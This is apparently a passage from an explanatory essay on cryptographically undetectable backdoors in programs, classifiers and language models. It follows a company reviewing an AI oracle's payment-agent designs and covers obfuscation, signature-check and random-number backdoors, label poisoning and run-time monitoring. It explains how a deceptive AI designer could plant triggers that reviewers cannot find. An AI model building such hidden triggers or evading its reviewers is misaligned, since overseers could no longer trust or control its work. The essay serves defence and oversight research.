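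None of this is close to practical use. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, estimates in *Obfuscation* (2026) that the running time of the well-founded schemes grows faster than the tenth power of the security parameter, usually set at 100 or 120. Doubling that parameter would make them more than a thousand times slower. In *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), he adds that an actual run would outlast the universe.

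Faster schemes rely on less tested assumptions. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replaced one very slow step with simple matrix products, which they estimate makes the step at least 2^118 times faster. That step now accounts for less than 10^−31 percent of the total, but the rest of the computation is still infeasible. One of their assumptions belongs to a family in which Hsieh and colleagues found counterexamples. The roadmap for *Machina iO*, a related project that Ethereum researchers run at PSE, set a target for the third quarter of 2026 of obfuscating programs with 64-bit inputs, which can hold eight characters of text, far less than a scanned invoice.

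A company reviewing a payment agent today therefore has little reason to expect provably secure iO in it. This could change if the oracle is much better at mathematics than its reviewers. The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported in October 2026 that more than 300 results from an internal OpenAI model had worried some leading cryptographers. An AI system might find a fast obfuscator for designers to use, or it might break the assumptions that make obfuscation secure. A reviewer with access to such an attack could then recover what the designer had hidden.

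### Encryption, messy code and neural networks

Anyone can run an obfuscated program as it is, and no key turns it back into the original. People often describe such programs as encrypted, but a computer can't run an ordinary encrypted program until somebody decrypts it, and whoever has the key can then read all of it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process encrypted data, but the results stay encrypted too, so an agent could not act on them without a key.

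Programmers also use "obfuscation" for code that is merely messy. They rename variables, shuffle instructions and add useless ones, often to protect commercial games from modification. Barak and colleagues reprint a prizewinning example from a 1998 contest, a Morse code translator that looks like a page of random punctuation. These tricks usually fail against determined attackers. Jain and colleagues report that in a 2021 contest for practical obfuscation methods, attackers broke all 97 entries before it ended. But those attackers knew there was something to find. A reviewer with a few hours and no particular suspicion could still miss a flaw that an expert would eventually uncover.

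Unlike obfuscated programs, ordinary neural networks are hard to understand as a by-product of training, not because anyone arranged their weights to conceal something. No theorem shows that understanding an ordinary trained network is infeasible, so better tools may make it easier. But a designer can use this obscurity to hide something, and cryptographers have used program obfuscation to construct backdoors in networks.

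### Rejecting whatever is obfuscated

Rejecting any obfuscated design is a good policy for the company's control program, because a designer who submits billions of unexplained numbers in place of a short program has failed to do the job. A sound reviewer would have to reject all the obfuscated agents anyway, since it can't tell those with a trigger from those without one.

There are honest reasons to obfuscate a program. Barak and colleagues imagine an inventor who has a secret method for factoring large numbers and wants to sell a program that uses it without revealing the method. The company has no reason to allow its oracle this secrecy, because it asked for the design in order to examine how it works.

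The company could also demand the original source and the random bits that the obfuscator used. It would then run the obfuscator itself and compare the result bit for bit with the program it was given, as with a reproducible build. The definition of iO requires the obfuscated program to give the same output as its source on every input, so a match would show that the source accurately describes the program's behavior, including any hidden trigger. But once the company has a readable source, it has little reason to run the obfuscated version.

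Applying the policy is harder when the designer doesn't admit to obfuscating anything. The definition of iO applies to the procedure that produces programs, so it doesn't classify individual programs as obfuscated or plain. Barak and colleagues point out that one valid but hopelessly slow procedure outputs the alphabetically first circuit with the right size and function. That circuit might be quite easy to read.

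A program's size can help the reviewer somewhat in detecting obfuscation. Lu, Mazor and colleagues prove in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that any efficient and secure iO must enlarge some circuits of *s* gates by at least a constant times *s*/log *s*, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. For a million gates, *s*/log *s* is about 50,000, or 5 percent. To notice an increase that small, the reviewer would have to know quite precisely how long the shortest honest program is, and honest programs are rarely as short as they could be. The known schemes add far more than this minimum, so a strict length limit would exclude them.

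A more workable rule is to reject anything that the reviewer can't explain. The designer then has to make the code clear, and nobody has to decide whether any obscurity is deliberate. The rule also catches messy code, which is a more likely problem at present than iO. But a reviewer can explain how a program works and still miss what it will do. The hash test at the start of this section is short and easy to explain, but the reviewer can't tell which input, if any, passes it. The reviewer therefore has to ask about data as well as instructions, and in particular why the program needs a 256-bit constant. Some agents need digital certificates or compressed tables, which also look random. The company can supply these itself and refuse any that arrive with the design.

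Even then, a wrong explanation can convince a reviewer. The fixed template for payment orders depends less on this kind of judgment. If it also keeps the rest of the program from changing the approved list or bypassing the lookup, an obfuscated component elsewhere can't cause a payment to an unlisted account, even if nobody notices the obfuscation.

Neither rule about readability works for the classifier. Nobody can explain each of its weights, so a company that rejected everything it couldn't explain would have to reject every neural network, including the ones it trained itself.

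## Undetectable backdoors in learned models: definitions and first constructions

The company could still train some classifiers itself, learn what honestly trained weights look like, and reject any classifier from the oracle that looks different. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this fails for some kinds of network, because a dishonest trainer can produce a backdoored classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one.

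"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier uses the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount to decide whether to approve the loan. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on past applications it withheld from the firm. But the firm may have built in a way to get any application approved after a slight change, such as different final digits in the requested amount, and it could sell this service to applicants. The accuracy check would not reveal the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain the right change by chance.

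### What "undetectable" means

The definition starts from an honest training method, *Train*, which takes labeled examples and returns a classifier *h* whose output is always 1 or −1. A backdoor for *Train* consists of two efficient algorithms:

- *Backdoor* is a dishonest training method. It takes the same kind of examples and returns a classifier *h̃* and a secret key.
- *Activate* takes an input *x* and the key, and returns an input *x′* close to *x* for which *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*).

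In the loan example, *Activate* is the service the firm sells. "Close" can mean that *x* and *x′* differ in few coordinates, or that the distance between them is small.

The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient algorithm *A*,

|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any power of the security parameter, the number that sets how long the keys are. Black-box undetectability requires this only for algorithms that send inputs to the classifier and read the outputs. White-box undetectability requires it even for algorithms that receive the complete classifier with all its weights, which is what the company's reviewer has. As with iO, the definition concerns the procedures that produce classifiers, not any single classifier.

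Goldwasser and colleagues define a separate property, non-replicability, for observers who see the backdoor in use. Suppose an observer has the classifier and can request the altered version *x′* of any input. The backdoor is non-replicable if these requests barely improve the observer's chance of producing a new pair of close inputs with different outputs, compared with someone who has only the classifier. Returning an *x′* that the observer received doesn't count. A firm selling loan approvals would want this property, because otherwise its customers could use the altered applications they bought to make and sell new ones.

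The definition has to be a comparison because small changes to an input often change the output of honestly trained classifiers too. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples, and anyone with enough access to a model can search for them. Adversarial examples arise unintentionally, whereas a trainer adds a backdoor deliberately and is the only one who has its key. A trainer can also add a backdoor to a model that had no adversarial examples.

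### Checksums and signatures

The simplest construction adds a checksum to an existing classifier. To backdoor a classifier of scanned invoices, an attacker divides the million dots of a scan into 128 groups and picks a secret random bit for each group. The checksum holds if, in every group, the number of black dots is odd where the secret bit is 1 and even where it is 0. The altered classifier gives the original classifier's answer unless the checksum holds, in which case it takes its answer from one particular dot.

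The checksum has a 2^−128 chance of holding on any given page, so testing will practically never reveal the backdoor. But somebody who knows the secret bits can make the checksum hold on any page by changing at most 129 of its million dots, up to one in each group plus the dot that sets the answer.

The secret bits are in the network, so a reviewer who reads it can find the checksum and use it. Anyone who collects enough altered pages can also work out the pattern and use it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature, which is made with a secret key and checked with a public key. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature on a new message, even given many signed ones.

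Their classifier treats every input as three parts: a message *w*, one bit *y*, and a string σ that might be a signature. It computes

*h̃*(*w*, *y*, σ) = (−1)^*y* if σ is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*), and *h*(*w*, *y*, σ) otherwise.

To activate the backdoor, the holder of the secret key leaves *w* unchanged, sets *y* to get the desired answer, and replaces σ with the signature of (*w*, *y*). With a 512-bit signature, this changes at most 513 dots on the page.

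This construction works for every classifier and every training method. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are enough to build a signature scheme. The altered classifier differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input would have forged a signature. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable. It is also non-replicable, because seeing signed messages doesn't help anyone sign a new one.

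Reading the code does not help a tester find a differing input either, because the network contains only the public key. But a reviewer who reads it may well notice that the network includes a signature check, and could then be sure that the classifier has a backdoor without being able to produce a single page that activates it. The company does not need such a page to reject the design, so it is safe from this construction as long as its reviewers recognize the check.

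Goldwasser and colleagues show how a four-layer network can check signatures from a lattice-based scheme. A trainer could run this network alongside a larger classifier without adding any layers. They think the combined network would look fairly natural, but they couldn't prove that the backdoor would be undetectable to someone with the weights.

### Changing only the random numbers

White-box undetectability needs a backdoor that leaves no extra component in the network. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for random Fourier features, a training method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007. The network has one hidden layer of *m* units. Unit *i* computes

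φ_*i*(*x*) = cos(2π(⟨*g_i*, *x*⟩ + *b_i*)),

where ⟨*g_i*, *x*⟩ means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The method draws every coordinate of *g_i* from the standard bell curve and *b_i* evenly from 0 to 1, and never adjusts them afterwards. Training only chooses the weights *w_i* in the final sum, and the classifier outputs the sign of *w*₁φ₁(*x*) + … + *w_m*φ_*m*(*x*).

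The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector *k* and draws the vectors *g_i* so that each ⟨*g_i*, *k*⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by a whole number of turns plus a half turn, which reverses its sign. For example, if ⟨*g_i*, *x*⟩ + *b_i* is 0.1, the unit outputs cos(36°), or about 0.81. If ⟨*g_i*, *k*⟩ is 3.5, the altered input gives 3.6 and an output of about −0.81. Every term in the final sum changes sign, so the classifier's answer flips unless the sum was so close to zero that the small deviations from a half turn matter. The key *k* can be zero in most coordinates, so that activating the backdoor changes only a few coordinates of the input.

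The vectors *g_i* now lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to *k*, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. Someone who looked along *k* would see the layers at once, but from almost any other direction the vectors look like ordinary draws from the bell curve. Finding the right direction is a form of Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), a variant of LWE that uses real numbers. In CLWE, one is given many random vectors *y*, each with a number *z* between 0 and 1, and must tell whether the numbers are random or each is the fractional part of γ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ + *e*, where *s* is a secret direction, γ a fixed scale and *e* a small error. Joan Bruna and colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). Researchers believe that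 even quantum computers can't do that efficiently.

Detecting the backdoor is therefore just as hard. If some test could tell backdoored classifiers from honest ones, it could also be used to find out whether a collection of vectors contains the hidden layers. Anyone could use the vectors as the *g_i*, train the final weights in the normal way, and run the test on the resulting classifier.

The trainer runs the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Publishing those numbers doesn't expose the backdoor, because the vectors *g_i* are the random numbers. Inspecting the training examples doesn't help either, because this kind of backdoor doesn't enter through their labels (Kaneko 2026, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*).

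Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy, because anyone who has both an original input and its backdoored version can subtract one from the other to get the key. In 2022, no known backdoor for a natural training method was both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

### A working version, and how much the key is worth

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the construction with ordinary scientific software. Their main model had 64 input coordinates, 1,200 hidden units and a key that changed 10 coordinates. Its accuracy was 68.8 percent, compared with 68.4 percent for a clean model. Adding the key to inputs reversed 87 percent of its answers, and 99.8 percent after they tightened one parameter. They ran six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the outputs, and found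 no significant difference between the backdoored model and a clean one.

This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but weaker evidence that nobody could detect it. The tests were general-purpose and didn't look specifically for hidden layers. The claim that CLWE is hard also concerns what happens as the dimension grows, and Collins and colleagues caution that they did not choose sizes at which the problem is known to be hard.

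In their control experiment, they added a random fake key in place of the real one, and the model still changed its answer on 49 percent of inputs. They took this as a sign that the backdoor responds specifically to the real key, since chance would give about the same rate. But it also means that someone without the key can reverse the classifier's answer roughly half the time. If attempts were independent, seven of them would give a 99 percent chance of at least one success.

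Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) state the objection in general terms in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can do with the best an efficient outsider can do, and consider a backdoor meaningful only if its strength is above 1. The Fourier-feature backdoor has a strength below 1, so an outsider can outdo the key holder. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing this.

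This is probably because the classifier is so sensitive to changes in its input. The key in the experiment has a length of about 6.3, and adding any vector of that length typically shifts the argument of each cosine by several full turns, which scrambles the output. Even a random vector of length 0.5 would spread these shifts almost evenly around the circle. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that, for inputs with *d* coordinates, their backdoor needs changes of only about *d*^ε for some small ε, while ordinary adversarial examples need about √*d*. That comparison does not hold for a classifier this sensitive.

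The key is still somewhat useful because its holder can reverse nearly any answer on the first attempt without a copy of the model, while an outsider has to check which changes work. More importantly, the company shouldn't trust this type of classifier with payments even if an honest person trained it.

### ReLU networks and Sparse PCA

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a second white-box construction for rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type of unit that outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. The network again has one hidden layer with random weights. It averages the units' outputs and outputs 1 if the average exceeds a threshold.

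In an honest network, the random weight vectors have variance 1 in every direction. The dishonest trainer gives them slightly more variance, 1 + θ, along one secret direction ν that involves only a few coordinates. Adding a multiple of ν to an input spreads out the weighted sums. Since the units set negative sums to zero and keep positive ones, their average output rises and can cross the threshold. The backdoor can only change the network's answer from −1 to 1.

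Detecting the backdoor means solving a version of Sparse PCA, the problem of noticing extra variance in an unknown direction with few nonzero coordinates. The evidence that this is hard comes from the planted clique problem. It starts with a random graph of *n* points, where a coin toss decides whether each pair is connected. Somebody may then have picked *k* points and connected all of them to each other, forming a clique, and the task is to tell whether this happened. In a random graph with a million points, cliques of more than 40 practically never occur by chance, so an exhaustive search would reveal a planted clique of 200. But when *k* is much smaller than √*n*, which is 1,000 here, nobody knows an efficient method. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), this is still so after decades of effort, and researchers have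 proved that several broad families of algorithms fail.

The strength of this backdoor is doubtful too. With inputs of length 1, θ = 0.5, and an activation that adds 3ν, the average output of the units rises from about 0.40 to about 1.52, which is above any threshold the construction allows. But in an honest network, adding almost any vector of length 3 lengthens the input enough to raise the average to about 1.26, which also exceeds those thresholds. The key becomes useful only if the company rejects inputs that are not of length 1. The key's holder can then scale the altered input back to length 1 and still get about 0.48, while a random change leaves the average near 0.40.

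Bogdanov and colleagues point out that both white-box constructions cover only networks with a single hidden layer. In both, that layer's weights keep their random initial values. A practical invoice classifier would have many layers, and training would normally adjust all of them, which might destroy the hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues call their Fourier result a proof of concept for this reason. Later constructions, including one by Bogdanov and colleagues, cover some deeper networks.

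### If the hardness assumptions fail

All of these results also depend on unproved assumptions, and AI systems have recently been testing such assumptions intensively. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for quantum-resistant cryptography.

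Separate results on lattices, published by Anthropic in November, include a quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, which several of those standards use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, notes that the attack is far too slow to threaten the standards in practice. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that structure, and CIRG considers the theoretical case for them stronger than before. The hardness of CLWE relies on lattices in general, so these findings make it slightly less likely that a reviewer could detect the Fourier-feature backdoor.

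The signature backdoor is harder to undermine because it can use any secure signature scheme. If one scheme were broken, a dishonest trainer could switch to another. If the oracle is the better cryptographer, it could also avoid problems it knows to be easy and keep using those that only look hard to people.

### What the theorems prove about safety and robustness

White-box undetectability means that a backdoored classifier is indistinguishable from an honestly trained one of the same type. Any efficient reviewer who accepts 90 percent of the honest classifiers will therefore accept about 90 percent of the backdoored ones. The company can still avoid the backdoor by rejecting every classifier of that type. Undetectability doesn't guarantee that the honest classifiers are safe, and the Fourier-feature classifiers show that they may not be.

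This makes it hard to certify robustness, meaning to establish that no small change to an input changes the answer. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers and has a white-box undetectable backdoor. In the backdoored classifiers, every input has a nearby one with the opposite answer, so a sound certifier must reject them all. If the certifier is also efficient, it can't tell the two kinds apart even by examining their weights, so it must reject practically all of the robust ones too.

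Goldwasser and colleagues write that this reasoning covers every robust training method, including those not yet invented. The claim holds for certifiers that only send queries, because the signature backdoor works for any method. For certifiers that read the weights, the argument requires a white-box undetectable backdoor for the particular training method, and the constructions here provide one only for two simple types of network.

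The argument also works in reverse. If an efficient and sound certifier accepts most of what a training method produces, that method can't have a white-box undetectable backdoor of the kind the certifier rules out. For example, a classifier might add up weighted dots and answer "unsure" whenever the total falls in a wide band between "hold" and "pay". If the band is wide enough, a reviewer can check the largest weight and prove that changing ten dots can never turn "hold" into "pay", whoever trained the classifier. The company may find such a simple classifier too inaccurate, but it does not have to give up on certification altogether.

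### Supplying the randomness and checking the run

The white-box backdoors enter through the random numbers, so the company could supply those itself. If it lacks the computing power to train the model, it could have the oracle do so and require a proof that the oracle ran the agreed method on the agreed data. Cryptographers call this verified delegation, and it lets a verifier with little computing power check a long calculation. An oracle that cheated would almost certainly fail the check.

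The proof must also cover the randomness. A proof covering only the method and the data would miss the Fourier-feature backdoor, because the dishonest trainer follows both exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the company provide the random numbers as part of the input, that the trainer prove it drew them properly, or that several servers generate them jointly, so that the result is random unless all the servers are dishonest. The main drawback is that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself.

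With random Fourier features, the company can draw fresh random numbers without noticeably reducing accuracy. If classifiers with newly drawn vectors were noticeably less accurate than the oracle's, measuring accuracy would detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules out.

All of this assumes that the company chose the training method. But the company went to the oracle for expertise as well as computing power, so the oracle may have designed the method too. The method could include a fixed list of 1,200 vectors for the hidden layer, which the oracle says suit invoices better than random ones. Or it could include a signature check that the oracle describes as a way to recognize authentic documents. The company could then run the method on its own machines, with its own random numbers wherever the method requires them, and still end up with a backdoored classifier and a valid proof that the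 run followed the method.

The definition of undetectability does not help here because it compares a classifier with what an honest method would have produced, and the company has no honest method to compare with when the designer wrote the method. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this case as considerably harder and leave it open. Replacing the oracle's vectors with random ones would remove anything hidden in them, but if the original vectors do suit invoices better, the company would also lose the improvement it asked for.

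The company could insist on a published training method that predates the oracle, for the same reason it might choose an old compiler. Such a method is probably good enough for reading invoices. It is much less attractive when people consult the oracle because no existing method can do the job.

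## How far undetectable backdoors reach into deep networks and language models

The company could ask for a deep network instead of one with a single hidden layer, but researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to some deep networks. The results depend on how the designer influences the model. A designer can tamper with the random numbers used in training, write the weights directly, or supply false labels for the training examples. Kaneko classifies backdoors by channels like these and proves that labels alone give the designer much less power than the other two.

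### Tampering with the randomness

Bogdanov and colleagues backdoor deep networks by changing only the random numbers in the first layer. Their theorem covers every efficient training method whose networks meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers from the bell curve, which training never changes. It turns *n* input numbers into a much smaller number *m* of outputs.
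- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, so they keep distant points apart and nearby points close.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as shades of gray from 0 to 255.

The first condition is fairly reasonable, because this kind of random compression roughly preserves the distances between inputs, and engineers use it to shrink data.

The dishonest trainer picks a secret key *z*, a list of *n* random signs (1 or −1), and draws each row of the matrix so that its entries, multiplied by the matching signs in *z*, add up to almost zero. Take a row with the four entries 0.8, −1.3, 0.4 and 0.9. With the key (1, 1, −1, 1), the sum is 0.8 − 1.3 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 0, so adding the key to any input leaves this row's output unchanged. If every row's sum is zero or close to it, the later layers receive almost the same numbers as before, and the network's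 output hardly changes. Someone inspecting the matrix could try all 16 possible keys if each row had four entries, but rows of a million entries have 2^1,000,000 possible keys.

Honest random matrices have such keys too, because there are so many sign patterns that a few nearly cancel in every row by chance. The dishonest trainer's only advantage is knowing one, which is why the two kinds of matrix look so similar. Their total variation distance, the largest difference in acceptance rates that any test can achieve, is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound holds even for tests with unlimited computing power, so undetectability here needs no hardness assumption.

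Suppose a scan has 1,000,000 grayscale pixels and the first layer has 10,000 outputs. Then √(*m*/*n*) is 0.1, which is small but not negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues give a fast test that achieves an advantage of this order by summing the squares of the matrix's entries. The sum averages 10^10 for an honest network, with a standard deviation of about 141,000, and is about 10,000 lower on average for a backdoored one. A reviewer applying this test to one network would guess right about 51 percent of the time. With a thousand networks from the same designer, all backdoored this way, the combined sum would average more than two standard deviations below that of honest networks.

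The backdoor's strength scales as 2^(*n*/*m*) divided by √(*nm*) and by a factor for how much the later layers distort distances. In the example, 2^100 is about 10^30 and √(*nm*) is 10^5, so the strength is about 10^25 before dividing by the distortion factor. An ordinary computer could not reach that strength, because standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits and the rounding errors would be larger than the tiny differences involved.

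This strength is limited, because the key only produces collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with nearly the same output. Its holder cannot choose what that output is. Adding the key once changes every dot by one shade, which nobody would notice, and adding it a hundred times covers the page in static, but in both cases the network gives nearly the same output as it did for the original page. That could matter if the company used a network to judge whether two pages match, but it does not help a thief turn "hold" into "pay". The second condition excludes the company's classifier anyway, because a network that reduces every page to one of two answers has to give some distant pages the same answer. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could gain stronger control.

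Bogdanov and colleagues also tried to find collisions without the key. With *n* = 100 and *m* = 10, the key reduced the difference in the first layer's output to about 10^−10, while the best of three search methods reached only 0.03. But the theorem does not cover a key that strong. At this size it covers differences of roughly 0.01 or more, ignoring constants, which is not much better than the search. They consider it plausible that no efficient test could detect the stronger backdoors either, but they have not proved it.

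### Writing the weights directly

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves that a designer who delivers finished weights can hide an undetectable backdoor in a network from any training method, provided that honest trainers obfuscate their networks too. The honest trainer converts the trained network into a logical circuit, applies an indistinguishability obfuscator, and converts the result back into a network. The dishonest trainer does the same but adds a hidden test to the circuit before obfuscating it. The proof relies on a pseudorandom generator, much like the argument for hiding a trigger in an obfuscated payment agent.

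This backdoor is far more useful to an attacker than a collision. The key holder can choose the output, and because the trigger is in the last digits of the input numbers, the change to the input can be as small as the designer likes. A digital signature also makes the backdoor non-replicable, meaning that someone who sees triggered inputs still can't make new ones without the key.

For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues hide a second, malicious model beside the honestly trained one. Text has no last digits to alter, so they assume there is a way to hide a message in an ordinary-looking prompt (steganography). They don't construct one, and they leave open whether a language model's backdoor can be non-replicable.

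The theorem's weak point is its condition that honest trainers also obfuscate their networks. It compares obfuscated networks with a backdoor to obfuscated networks without one, so a company loses nothing by refusing all obfuscated networks. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest firms have reason to obfuscate, to protect trade secrets and private training data. That may be true of a commercial supplier, but it hardly applies to an oracle. The known obfuscators are also far too slow to be practical.

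In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues used cryptographic functions to build a backdoor into a language model's weights. No reviewer using an efficient algorithm could find an input that activates it, but the method does not make the altered weights indistinguishable from those of a model without a backdoor.

Two papers from May 2026 deal with image classifiers of the kind people train in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start from a trained classifier and alter only its last layers. They add ordinary random noise to some of the weights, plus extra noise along a secret direction that involves few coordinates. A small change to the image then pushes the network's internal signal along that direction, which makes the altered layers output a class the attacker chose.

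Their theorem compares this classifier with a reference version that has only the ordinary noise. They prove that telling the two apart is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, the problem used to build the earlier backdoor for ReLU networks. They also prove that small enough noise doesn't change the classifier's answers where the original was confident enough, so the reference version is as harmless as the original.

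In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that honest training does not produce the reference version. This is a serious gap because the theorem does not rule out a test that separates backdoored classifiers from ordinary ones, perhaps by detecting the noise. Choudhary and colleagues reason that a correct detector must not flag the reference version, since it is harmless. Their argument matters for a public website that hosts other people's models and can't turn away harmless ones, but the company can reject any classifier with unexplained noise.

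Choudhary and colleagues tested three types of network on three standard sets of images. The backdoor worked on an average of 61 to nearly 100 percent of altered images, depending on the network and image set. Three existing detection programs did little better than chance. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.2 to 9.1 percentage points.

The larger losses in accuracy are a problem for the guarantee. On photographs of house numbers, the ResNet-18 network scored 94.3 percent with noise alone and 85.2 percent with the backdoor. A reviewer who knew what accuracy to expect could usually tell the two apart by measuring it. The theorem rules out such a test only in the limit, as the layers grow wider, so it evidently does not describe this network. The Vision Transformer, a more modern type of network, lost at most 1.4 points, so accuracy would be a much weaker clue.

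Eggen and colleagues take a direction that the network has already learned, such as the one a classifier uses to distinguish ships from trucks, and strengthen it in a single layer. They conjecture, but don't prove, that detection is infeasible in practice. A proof would need a mathematical description of the weights that honest training produces, which nobody has. The direction is also not random, and they accept that a capable reviewer could estimate it. The conjecture also assumes that the reviewer can't train clean networks for comparison, which may not hold for a model as small as an invoice classifier.

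In the experiments, the backdoored networks assigned altered images to the intended wrong class 85 to 100 percent of the time, but many of these images also fooled the clean network. The backdoor's value to an attacker varied a great deal between classes. In one Vision Transformer, altered pictures of cars passed as trucks 95 percent of the time with the backdoor and 91 percent without it, so the backdoor added almost nothing to an ordinary adversarial example. For one pair of blood cell types, the backdoor raised the rate from 0 to 89 percent.

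### Supplying false labels

Suppose instead that the company trains the classifier itself, using a published method and its own random numbers, and the oracle only labels the training pages "pay" or "hold". The oracle could assign the label "pay" to every page that contains a certain pattern, so that the classifier might learn that rule. Kaneko proves that such a backdoor can't have the one-sided secrecy of a cryptographic key.

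The theorem applies when the trigger rule, which determines whether an input is a trigger, affects training only through the labels. The training examples must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is meant to work. The network's structure, its starting weights and the random numbers used in training must not depend on the rule.

Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 labeled examples to install a rule that determines which inputs are triggers. The trained model responds to triggers and to little else, so the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with 10,000 labeled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognizes triggers equally well. Therefore, if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, nobody can install it through labels. A secret key does not help the attacker, because it can affect the weights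 only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and Google. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

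With 10,000 triggers in the training data, accuracy on new lists under the easy rule was 86 to 94 percent for the attacker's models and 85 to 93 percent for the defender's. Under the hard rule, both stayed at about 50 percent on new lists, the same as guessing, even though the attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples. The defender trained models to answer yes or no instead of copying the attacker's procedure exactly, so the symmetry doesn't seem to depend on an exact copy. Three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, showed the same pattern.

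The main limitation is that the defender needs labeled examples that include triggers. A company that has never seen a trigger can't use this method, and the theorem does not show that such a company could detect the backdoor at all. Kaneko tested how much this matters using triggers made of up to ten strings, all of which had to be present. An existing tool searched the backdoored model for likely triggers, and the model's own responses supplied the labels. For one or two strings, this worked as well as using the true labels. For three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples, and for ten it usually failed even with 10,000.

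The payment company may be better able than most to find triggers. If it has the oracle's labels, its clerks can recheck them, and any page the oracle wrongly marked "pay" is a possible trigger.

The theorem also doesn't cover a designer who chooses the training pages with the secret rule in mind. An oracle that delivers a complete design can do this, because it controls the pages, the randomness and the weights. The company can remove that control by training the classifier itself on its own invoices. The oracle then has no direct way to teach the classifier how to respond to a pattern that appears in none of those invoices. But the company's clerks have already decided which of those invoices to pay, so the oracle then contributes little.

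### Which hardness assumptions the results need

Kaneko's theorem needs no hardness assumption, but most of the backdoor constructions do. Assuming that Sparse PCA is hard gives a weaker guarantee than most cryptographic assumptions. Choudhary and colleagues note that some algorithms solve Sparse PCA in less than exponential time, so they can prove only that a detector's advantage shrinks toward zero as the layers grow wider, not that it becomes negligible in the cryptographic sense. They also can't say how fast the advantage shrinks, because the hardness of Sparse PCA rests on the planted clique conjecture, which doesn't specify a rate.

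The newer post-quantum standards are meant to resist quantum computers, and Bogdanov and colleagues point out that cryptographers examined the assumptions behind them extensively. Several of those standards rely on lattice problems, and so do some of the backdoor results:

| Result | What it assumes | Relation to the post-quantum standards |
|---|---|---|
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Lattice problems are hard in the worst case | Close: several standards use lattices with extra structure |
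| Kalavasis and colleagues | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Partial: some obfuscators use lattices, but the best-founded ones also need pairings, which a quantum computer would break |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Sparse PCA is hard, based on planted clique | None |
| Eggen and colleagues | A conjecture about trained weights | None |

The Fourier-feature backdoor belongs with the first row because its assumption also follows from the hardness of lattice problems. Lattice-based assumptions are the best tested of the group, since an efficient attack on lattices would threaten the cryptographic systems that governments and companies are now adopting.

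If one of these assumptions failed, the reviewer would not necessarily be able to detect the backdoor. Sparse PCA is provably at least as hard as finding planted cliques, and it could remain hard even if finding planted cliques turned out to be easy. For the backdoor in the compressing first layer, even a very fast lattice algorithm would not help with detection, because the distribution of backdoored matrices is almost identical to that of honest ones, regardless of the reviewer's computing power. Such an algorithm could let outsiders find collisions without the key, making the key worthless, but they could find collisions in honest networks too.

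## Catching or removing a backdoor without first detecting it

The undetectability theorems concern static detection, in which a reviewer has only the model and must decide whether it contains a backdoor. But a backdoor does no harm until somebody sends the model a trigger. A program that monitors the model in use can therefore examine the input containing the trigger, which the reviewer never had, and it only has to decide whether each input is a trigger. Researchers call this detection at run time.

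No reviewer can feasibly find the memo that passes the control program's hash test. But when that memo arrives, the program takes a branch it has never taken before. A monitor that watches for new branches can hold the payment, so the company doesn't need to know in advance whether the memo exists.

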